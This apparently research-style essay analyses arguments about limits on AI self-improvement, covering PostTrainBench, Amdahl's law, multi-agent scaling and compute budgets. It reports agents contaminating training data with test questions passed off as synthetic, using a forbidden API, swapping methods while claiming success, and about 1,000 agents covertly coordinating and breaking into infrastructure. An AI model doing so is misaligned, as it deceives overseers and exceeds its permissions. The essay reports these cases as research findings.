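More than a third of that progress came from function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program. Another quarter came from multiple-choice science questions, where the score rose from 8.5% to 25.5%. Random guessing would get 25%. The base models had scored below that mainly because they failed to answer in the expected format, so much of this gain came from better formatting rather than improved ability in science.

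With a few solved examples in the prompt and no training, the base models scored 18.1%. The models that Opus 4.6 post-trained autonomously for ten hours scored five points higher, but function calling accounts for the whole lead. On the other six tests combined, they scored slightly lower than the base models given examples.

On function calling, though, agents sometimes beat official post-training. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma 3 4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version, and an agent brought another model, SmolLM3, to 91% against 84%. Official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours, but it has to produce a model that also chats, reasons and behaves safely, while the agent's model only had to pass one test. The 89% may also be inflated, because in other runs the same agent repeatedly trained on function-calling test data.

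All this fits Lambert's description of agents that are good at hill climbing. The combined *PostTrainBench* score averages 28 single-purpose runs, although Epoch AI's page on the benchmark treats it as a measure of "broad post-training competence" because it covers several models and tests. An agent could reach 100% without ever producing one model that does well on all seven tests, and producing such a model is much closer to the skill Lambert is talking about.

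### Cheating, and what has happened since

Lambert predicted that progress on PostTrainBench would quickly become distorted, and some of it already was. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the runs and gave any run it flagged the base model's score. In an extended round of tests, the audit raised 23 flags across five agents, including 12 in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Opus 4.6 copied test questions into training data that it presented as synthetic, and in one case it changed the functions' names but kept their logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags.

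Other agents broke the rules after their own attempts had failed. Kimi K2.5 couldn't fine-tune a working model, so it submitted the official version and admitted this in a note in the code. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's API to generate training data. Around hour seven, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

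This behaviour is a more serious version of the problem Lambert raises about single numbers. If an agent can raise a score without improving the model, a faster search will also find more ways to do that. A lab can audit the runs, but auditing takes effort and can miss things.

Still, the scores rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% early in 2026. Rank and colleagues expected reaching about 30% to be fairly easy, since it mostly requires teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Reaching 50% or more would probably take reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's outputs, or new methods. In their tests, every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning on example answers, and only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning. Many agents stopped hours before the deadline.

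Researchers have since built systems for this benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that raised scores by organising the agent's work. DataMaster keeps a shared record of attempts to find and prepare data, while AutoTrainess splits the job into explicit stages for planning, data, training and evaluation. In the same tests, GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% with AutoTrainess and 23.2% without it. RSI-Dojo goes further by generating many post-training tasks so that a model can learn the skill directly. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) compared such specialised systems with general coding agents running newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still with one GPU and ten hours per task.

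Agents will probably get much better at PostTrainBench, since labs can now train them for it. That would show that reinforcement learning can teach agents post-training when the goal is one score and each attempt takes hours. It would be weaker evidence that agents can learn to train a leading model, where improving one ability can damage another and the final attempt takes months.

### When AI improves only part of the process

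In this debate, "narrow" can mean that an AI is good at AI research but poor at most other work, or that it is good at some parts of AI research but poor at the rest. The two meanings have different consequences for self-improvement.

To separate AI research from other work, Cunningham and colleagues' model distinguishes *narrow* capability, which helps improve algorithms, from *broad* capability, which raises economic output. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only narrow capability, so an AI that was superb at improving training algorithms but mediocre at law, sales and management could still drive such acceleration.

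How much broad capability improves then depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to it. If that share keeps shrinking, for example because good data on practical work is scarce, algorithmic progress could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. Lambert's point about models that look better on paper than in use describes this situation. It is a good reason to doubt that progress on research benchmarks will transform every job at once. But it doesn't show that the self-improvement loop will slow down, and narrow progress might later spill over into other tasks.

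Lambert's conclusion needs AI to be narrow within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a *growth spurt*, a temporary acceleration that stalls because AI is improving only part of the process. Suppose training requires two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process takes 50 GPU-hours and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 GPU-hours to 55, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. However good the AI becomes, training can never become more than twice as efficient.

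The next table shows a case much more favorable to AI, in which it can improve 95 of the 100 hours. It applies the growth equation to those 95 hours, with computing fixed and the average estimates λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

| Gain in overall efficiency | Gain needed in the part AI improves | Share of remaining cost that AI can reduce | Growth rate (start = 1) | Growth rate if AI could improve everything |
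|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 3-fold | 3.4-fold | 85% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5-fold | 6.3-fold | 75% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 19-fold | 50% | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 15-fold | 57-fold | 25% | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Growth peaks at about 1.2 times its starting rate, when efficiency has roughly tripled, and then falls. Five hours out of a hundred are enough to make the loop's acceleration temporary. This is the best formal support for Lambert's first friction, and it partly supports his remark that engineering gains are "fixed improvements". Low limits on improvement have a similar effect. If a lab's low-level code already runs at 50% of the chips' maximum speed, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

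The calculation assumes that the remaining five hours never get shorter. In practice people would keep trying to shorten them, and would give them most of their attention because they now took up most of the time. The spurt would also resume if AI learned to help with that work. So the outcome depends on whether some part of AI research stays hard for AI to speed up for a long time, or whether each bottleneck is removed soon after it starts to matter.

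In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) wrote in September that he expects the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster in the near future. He doesn't expect the same speedup in coming up with hypotheses and building intuition, because people have to understand the results, and better tools will improve human understanding only marginally.

### Can models choose the next experiment?

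Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of part of that judgement. The company took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Various Claude models were shown the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

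Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These figures allow a comparison between the models, but they don't show that either had surpassed human researchers, because Anthropic chose moments at which the human had gone wrong. With 129 cases, each percentage is uncertain by eight or nine points either way, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. Since Claude was the judge, some of the improvement might reflect a taste that Claude models share.

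The test also concerns small decisions, such as where to look next when a run crashes. These are part of research judgement, but they are much smaller than deciding which research programme deserves a month of a lab's computing. Anthropic itself reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals.

The gap is much smaller when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Like autoresearch, this task has a single number to improve and a quick way to check the result.

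A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 went further, testing how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers compared the weak model's performance with that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and measured how much of this gap each approach closed. Two people closed 23% of it in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

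That is more than tuning a few settings. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The imperfect transfer is what one would expect if Lambert is right. It is more relevant to his argument than a low score would have been, because the agents did extremely well on a measure that didn't fully capture what the lab needed.

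Anthropic replies that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If most progress comes from this work, automating it matters a great deal even if models never develop good taste. This is a strong answer to Lambert's worry about paradigm shifts. It is less convincing about the last few per cent of post-training, where the work is also incremental but fixing one problem can cause another.

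Attempts to automate whole research projects show what can go wrong when nobody supplies a reliable score. For *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a chain of six agents to turn a machine learning idea into a paper. Three of the four ideas they tried failed during the experiments or their evaluation. The fourth became a paper reporting a negative result on detecting attempts to trick a model into unsafe answers. A conference that required AI systems as lead authors accepted it.

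In one failed attempt, the plan called for an agent to combine two existing methods in a model that learns to predict its environment. Training ran into time limits with only 1% of the steps complete. The agent treated the slowness as an error, replaced the method with a simpler standard one, and described the replacement as more efficient and in line with current research. The code could now run, but it no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this *implementation drift*. They also saw agents use outdated libraries despite explicit instructions, lose track of earlier decisions, and declare success when an experiment had plainly failed.

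These agents used models from 2025, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, so they are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. But some of the same problems appear in later work. *Agon* (2026), which describes a large automated research system, reports that the system drops an idea after one negative result, even though a bug in the code is the likelier explanation. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which had one of three papers accepted at a workshop. The system's language-modelling experiments sometimes looked impressive because information about later words had leaked into the model's input. The paper predicts that newer models will soon solve the problems with debugging and long-term consistency. That seems likely, because these are problems of execution, the area that has improved fastest.

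### Why mathematics moved first

The results of autumn 2026 make it hard to argue that AI can only tune what people have already invented. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part conditions. Most computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. OpenAI's AI refuted the same assumption that month with a computer-checked proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

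Lambert gave an answer in September, before these results appeared. He thinks current techniques can solve problems that people know how to state, but do not generalise especially well to harder, unfamiliar problems in fields where answers can only be partly checked. He wrote that progress in mathematics is "an exception, rather than a rule".

Much of the difference comes from how easily results can be checked. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and in October posted solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%. That is an excellent result when wrong answers take little time and compute to produce and reject, but no lab could train 4,000 frontier models to find the 372 good recipes. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time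 and compute, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes a lot, as in choosing an architecture.

But an easy check isn't enough by itself. The agents could easily score a model on PostTrainBench whenever they liked, yet Opus 4.6 reached only 5% on competition maths. It had to spend hours training a model before it had anything to score. Progress depends on how much time and compute a whole attempt takes, and in AI research most of that is used before the check.

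The check also has to be hard to fool. A proof checker accepts only correct proofs, but a model can pass a benchmark by memorising the answers. The stronger the search, the more likely it is to find ways to raise the score without getting closer to the goal.

So the friction is real, but Lambert is partly wrong about its source. He worries that models won't make sufficiently original discoveries, but the 3-SAT algorithm is strong evidence that they can. The better argument is that ideas in AI are expensive to test and the available scores are unreliable. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) comes closer to this view. He accepts that models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of GPUs within a few years, which will make experiments far easier, but he doubts that this will dramatically change the nature of the models.

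However, the amount of compute needed to test an idea can change. Scaling laws already let labs use small pretraining runs to predict the loss of large ones. Post-training has no equally dependable method, and in November Lambert listed scaling laws for reinforcement learning among the field's most underexplored questions. If researchers or their agents find small experiments that reliably predict how a full-sized model will behave, much more of AI research will start to resemble mathematics in this respect.

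## Do more AI agents in parallel stop helping?

If ideas in AI became cheap to test, a lab could put thousands of agents to work on them at once. Lambert doubts this would help nearly as much as it sounds, and in the Interconnects AI essay he calls the limited benefit of adding agents the biggest problem for rapid improvement in AI. A lab may have the equivalent of 10,000 remote workers in a data centre, but he thinks it will be nearly impossible to direct all of them at one problem.

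Lambert gives the example of a single researcher who moves from writing code by hand to autocomplete and then to autonomous agents, gaining a lot each time. Running three or four agents on different parts of a problem is still a large gain. A few people can get more out of 30 or 40. Hardly anyone could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks every day, and Lambert expects AI models that manage other agents to have the same trouble "soon enough".

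In this picture, three things limit the gain from adding agents: some research steps have to wait for earlier ones, similar agents repeat each other's ideas, and people have to supervise the work. Better models should reduce the need for supervision fastest. They won't automatically have more varied ideas, and they can't do much to shorten an experiment that takes a week to run.

### Amdahl's law

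Lambert illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with many processors. Let p be the share of a job that workers can divide among themselves, and N the number of workers. The job then gets faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1−p) + p/N)

The remaining share, 1−p, is serial, so it takes as long however many workers there are. If p = 0.9, a job that takes one agent ten hours includes one hour of serial work. Four agents finish the job 3.1 times as fast as one agent, 40 finish it 8.2 times as fast, and 400 finish it 9.8 times as fast. No number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast, because the serial work still takes an hour.

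The same arithmetic applies when one part of a job speeds up for any other reason, as in Lambert's forecast that experiments will become ten times faster but forming hypotheses will not. Suppose experiments take 70% of the time in a research project. A tenfold speed-up cuts that to 7% of the original time, and the other 30% doesn't change, so the project becomes only 2.7 times as fast. If experiments take 90% of the time, it becomes 5.3 times as fast. Lambert doesn't estimate how much of the time experiments take, so his forecast is compatible with either figure.

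The main objection is that the serial share can change. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, and Amdahl's law doesn't rule this out. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast*, which introduces a faster way of running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, describes a modest step in this direction. OpenAI's researchers often run a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning. With the faster model, they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. However, the gain comes from faster searching, querying and summarising, and a long training run takes as long as before.

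The computer scientist John Gustafson raised a different objection in 1988. People who get a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem instead of solving the old one sooner. If the serial part doesn't grow with the problem, N processors do (1−p) + p·N times as much work as one processor could in the same time, where p is the parallel share of the time on the big machine. If the serial part takes 10% of that time, they do 0.1 + 0.9N times as much.

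| Agents | Speed-up on a fixed job, 10% serial | Speed-up on a fixed job, 1% serial | Work done in the same time, 10% serial (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 28.8 | 36 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 80 | 360 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 99 | 9,000 |

Gustafson's case is closer to what AI labs do. They want the best model they can get by the next big training run, and more agents would let them try more ideas before it starts. So Amdahl's law understates the value of extra agents. But Gustafson's formula measures work, and 360 times as much work brings far less than 360 times as much progress if most of it goes into testing the same ideas.

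### Do copies of a model have the same ideas?

Lambert expects repetition because similar models are "sampling from the same distribution of solutions". Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much a team's answers overlap. They started from a standard formula in survey statistics. If the correlation between any two agents' answers is ρ (rho), then N agents provide as much evidence as

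N_eff = N/(1 + (N−1)·ρ)

independent ones. As the team grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 agents are worth 99 independent agents. At 0.5, they are worth two.

Their main experiments used teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each copy answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing everyone else's. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the correlation was already about 0.97 before the copies saw each other's answers. On math word problems, where an answer could be any number, the correlation started at 0.51 and rose to 0.78 after discussion.

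Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured variety by how widely the answers were spread. On the word problems, 30 agents that discussed their answers had about as much variety as 1.8 independent agents. When each agent reconsidered only its own answer, the figure was about 6. Discussion made individual agents more accurate on balance, but so did reconsidering alone, and the two differed by at most three percentage points.

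Changing how often the agents communicated, or with how many others, didn't overcome the ceiling. The only change that did was mixing equal numbers of models from three developers. This supports Lambert's remark that the problem is worst while models are so similar. It also suggests that a lab running thousands of copies of its own best model is using the least varied set of agents it could.

Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies of a model would share the same biases, even if each were as clever as Einstein. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But Trammell expects this to change because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so further training could eventually make a team of AIs more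 varied than any human team.

The experiment also makes repetition look worse than it would be in research. Each question has one right answer, so some of the agreement comes from several agents being right. The formula for N_eff applies to pooling answers, as in a vote, but a lab looking for a better training method needs only one agent to find it.

Suppose each attempt by a model has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.4% with four agents, 33% with 400, and over 99.9% with 10,000. The extra agents help a lot even though they all sample from the same distribution, so Lambert's premise isn't enough to produce the saturation he predicts. He also needs the good idea to be one the model would never propose, or the good attempt to be hard to pick out from the thousand bad ones.

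In AI research, picking out a good idea from many often takes a lot of computing. One reader of the essay asked Lambert on Interconnects AI whether much of research would eventually become tasks with easily checked results, on which labs could use huge numbers of agents "without much friction". Repeating an idea on those tasks would mostly waste computing, but when checking requires a long training run, each repeat would also take up scarce chips.

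### What does coordination cost?

Agents that work on parts of one job also have to tell each other what they have found. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It kept the prompts, tools and total compute the same across 260 combinations.

Teams helped most on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. A team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. Teams did worst on a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones. Every kind of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent, and agents that worked separately and pooled their results did 70% worse. Errors also spread much more in teams without a coordinator to check the work. Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent keeps the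 whole history of a task in view, while a team loses some of that history when it compresses it into messages. Lambert used "lossy" in this ordinary information-theory sense in his essay, but his readers had missed it.

Several studies from 2026 report similar losses:

- *Silo-Bench* (2026) divides the information needed for a task among the agents and compares them with one agent that has all of it. Two agents lost 15 to 49% of the single agent's success rate, and 50 agents lost 80 to 100% on the harder tasks.
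- *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises and then falls as a team of identical models grows. The number of tokens grows with the square of the team's size, so doubling the team makes it about four times as expensive. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight.
- *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a team from 10 agents to 20. Most models completed more tasks in total, but the efficiency with which they did so fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

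In the growth equation, losses like these would appear as a smaller λ, the exponent for duplicated effort. But the tests put groups of agents at a disadvantage. In *Silo-Bench*, the single agent starts with everything it needs, which isn't possible when a project is too big for one agent to take in at once. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing among the agents, so each had less to work with. That is a fair way to compare designs, but a lab that expects an intelligence explosion plans to add agents and computing together.

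The difference matters for their finding that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than 45% of a benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results for "ultra", a setting that runs four agents by default and uses more tokens. Ultra raised the score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work), from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp (web research), and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro (security). The single agent was already far above 45% on all three. On Terminal-Bench, the team of agents removed more than a quarter of the remaining failures and also finished sooner.

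Agents may also get better at working together. Many early teams were ordinary models that developers had connected with elaborate prompts, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this wouldn't last. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency per agent rises at first and then falls as the team grows, but that more structured coordination reduced the overhead. So some of the measured loss comes from poor coordination, which labs can fix and have a strong commercial reason to fix.

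### Who finds work for 400 agents?

Lambert's own example is mostly about the person in charge. If a researcher spends ten minutes a day briefing each agent and checking its work, an eight-hour day is enough for 48 agents, roughly the number at which Lambert thinks most people stop benefiting from more. If the agents become reliable enough to need only one minute each, the same researcher can handle 480 without getting any better at managing them.

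Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cites OpenAI figures showing that token use per researcher rose 124-fold while each researcher ran only 60% more experiments. Limits on how much work researchers can supervise could explain part of that gap, but so could a shortage of chips for experiments, or models that use far more tokens on each task. The two figures can't separate these explanations.

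OpenAI's largest known team of agents suggests that people don't have to assign the tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, discussed the result on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to 许's Chinese account of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, agents can divide up work, review each other and form hierarchies by themselves. Lambert expected models to run out of tasks for other agents, but on this problem they evidently found enough. However, mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely. Deciding what a lab should work on is a different job, and Lambert thinks people will keep it.

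People may also keep supervising agents that could manage without them. Brown described an incident in which about 1,000 agents that OpenAI was evaluating separately found a way to communicate and began to coordinate without anyone noticing. They eventually broke into some of OpenAI's infrastructure. He suspects they coordinated because they had earlier been trained in cooperative groups. The training that makes large teams productive can therefore give a lab a reason to check them more closely, which slows them down.

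### Brown's case for mass inference

Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, told Patel (2026) in *Noam Brown* that such models do better on almost any reasoning test the longer they think. But nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, and running many agents in parallel gets more thinking done in the same time. This is less efficient, because no single agent has all the context, but Brown considers it very effective when done well. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, he proposed replacing single benchmark scores with curves that show how performance rises with computing.

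In the Navier–Stokes run, agents working in parallel used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 13 million each. Patel calculated that one person would need 4,000 years of full-time thinking to match that. He was surprised that the penalty for working in parallel wasn't larger.

In 许's transcript, Brown says that on some benchmarks four agents finish in half the time one agent takes, at twice the cost, and that 16 agents show a similar pattern with slightly lower efficiency. Web research is very easy to divide among agents, mathematics is fairly easy, and writing a novel is almost impossible.

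These figures can support very different forecasts. Under Amdahl's law, a twofold speed-up from four agents means that a third of the work is serial, so no team could be more than three times as fast as one agent. If speed instead doubles every time the number of agents quadruples, 10,000 agents are 100 times as fast as one. OpenAI hasn't tried the problem with a single agent, and Brown says that careful experiments with thousands of agents would cost too much. He gives the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit for the proof and thinks a very strong general model was the main reason for the success.

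Brown doesn't expect AI research to become 100 times faster overnight. Mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, but machine learning researchers have to train models and wait for the results, often one after another. He thinks a threefold speed-up would already be enormous, and he doesn't rule out 50% or tenfold. According to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of an earlier interview, he also described self-improvement as a gradual change in how researchers work. He and Lambert largely agree on the importance of serial experiments.

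Two days after the podcast, Lambert wrote that it had made him appreciate how much mass inference could speed up progress in the short term. He wrote that labs will use thousands of agents on important problems with measurable results, but warned against mistaking these gains for the results of RSI. He argued that gains from inference scaling should be fairly predictable, whereas the results of RSI are highly uncertain.

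Lambert is right to distinguish running more agents from AI self-improvement. A lab that runs ten times as many copies on ten times as many chips gets more done, but the copies are no better than before, and the gains stop growing when the lab stops adding chips. The Navier–Stokes proof shows what a strong model can do with a lot of computing, but it doesn't show that AI is improving AI. However, running many agents can also start self-improvement if they find ways to run models like themselves with less computing. The useful test for self-improvement is whether research keeps speeding up when the amount of computing stays fixed.

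Naam makes a related distinction between speed and intelligence. He argues that adding agents solves many problems sooner but does much less to make harder problems solvable. He finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. That conclusion extends the results of small experiments to billions of agents, which is at least as risky as assuming that the gains continue. The distinction is also less clear in research, because a problem that would take one agent decades is one it can't solve in practice.

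### Can the ceiling rise?

Trammell argues that the ceiling set by Amdahl's law depends on technology. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the factory, they could run many of those tests at once. He calls such tools, including software that coordinates teams of agents, *parallelization technology*. A lab's useful research is then limited by its supply of researchers or its ability to use them together, whichever is scarcer.

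This changes what we can conclude from the estimates of r. The standard growth equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of effective research, the usual conclusions still hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion can happen but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

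The slowest of these cases resembles lossy self-improvement, and it can happen even if extra agents still help. Lambert's "strict saturation" is a stronger claim, and he doesn't explain why agents that can improve training code couldn't also improve the tools that coordinate them. Trammell expects a large one-time jump when AI takes over research, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. Raising the ceiling further would itself be a research problem, with steps that must be done in order.

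He proposes an experiment that would test this much more directly than quiz questions. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined task, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure how far each group got in a fixed period. They would then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see whether these changed the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

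## Can computing, money and company politics hold progress back?

The third friction in Lambert's Interconnects AI essay is that thousands of agents need chips to run on and more for their experiments, and people decide how many they get. AI companies raise money, buy computing, earn revenue from it and raise more, all while spending heavily on research. Research leaders oversee both the researchers and the AI models, and they choose which projects to fund.

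Lambert writes that most of the early improvements from AI are local and use less than $1 million of computing a day. He thinks it unlikely that any lab will set aside billions of dollars of computing for AI models to run entire experiments without people. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 million a day. The local work is less than 1% of that.

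In March Lambert wrote that this "isn't a substantial friction", but in his September post on RSI he called resource bottlenecks and politics "a major factor" and added that AI can do much less to speed them up. He doesn't explain the change. The March passage is mostly about politics, though, while in September he also stressed the exponential cost of scaling. That is a different problem, because managers can approve a budget much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

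Slow decisions would also matter more during a fast takeoff than they do now. If managers take a week to approve a three-month training run, they add about 8% to the time. If better methods cut the run to nine days, the same week adds almost 80%. This is Amdahl's law again, because better training methods don't speed up the approval. Company politics could therefore be only a small drag today, as Lambert says, and still limit a fast takeoff. But the company controls this delay, and a lab racing its rivals could reduce it by approving many runs at once or letting models approve the smaller ones.

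### Where the research computing goes

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a released model. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from figures the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference compute and, by Epoch AI's estimate, $2 billion on research. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

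It then estimated the cost of the final runs. GPT-4.5, for example, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. The central estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs was about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending. The rest went to trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

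In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because one model accounts for about 40% of the training total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. All three percentages measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

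This split can support either side. If research consists mostly of expensive experiments, a lab with a million AI researchers and no extra chips would leave them waiting to run their experiments. But if most of the budget goes on finding out what works, researchers who choose better experiments can save a great deal. Halving OpenAI's 2024 spending outside the final runs would have freed about $2.25 billion, more than four times the cost of those runs.

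### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one can easily make up for less of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other. A standard formula covers both cases. Let L be research labour, whether from people or AI, and E be experimental compute, the computing that researchers use to test ideas. With equal weights, useful research effort is

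F = (½·E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily a lab can swap one input for the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a lab that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing to labour by σ%. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(E·L).

The table holds experimental compute fixed and multiplies research labour.

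| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

With σ = 0.5 and fixed experimental compute, a workforce 1,000 times as large makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, and almost all of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. The basic growth model with λ = 0.6 gave a figure of 63 times for the same workforce because it left out the need for experiments.

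A ceiling can still be high. At σ = 0.8, effort can rise 16-fold before labour stops helping, and with λ = 0.6 that would make progress about five times as fast. So even if experimental compute is a bottleneck, AI may speed up research a great deal before reaching that limit. These figures assume equal weights only for convenience, and different weights would move the ceiling.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what σ means for self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips. When σ is above 1, an explosion depends, as before, on whether the workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion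 without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They then tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024. They combined estimates of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, and looked at how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes.

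Their alternative calculation assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments, large enough to show what will work in the next leading model. These experiments need more computing as the leading models grow. This assumption gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

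The two estimates differ because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. If calculations become ten times cheaper while leading models become a hundred times larger, a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. Over the decade, the labs moved their spending from wages towards computing. If researchers need calculations, the labs were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as one would expect if computing can substitute for researchers' labour. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, the labs were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

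Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two calculations. Their data fit the one based on raw computing better, but adding the size of leading models to the regression changed σ completely, which should not have happened if that calculation were correct.

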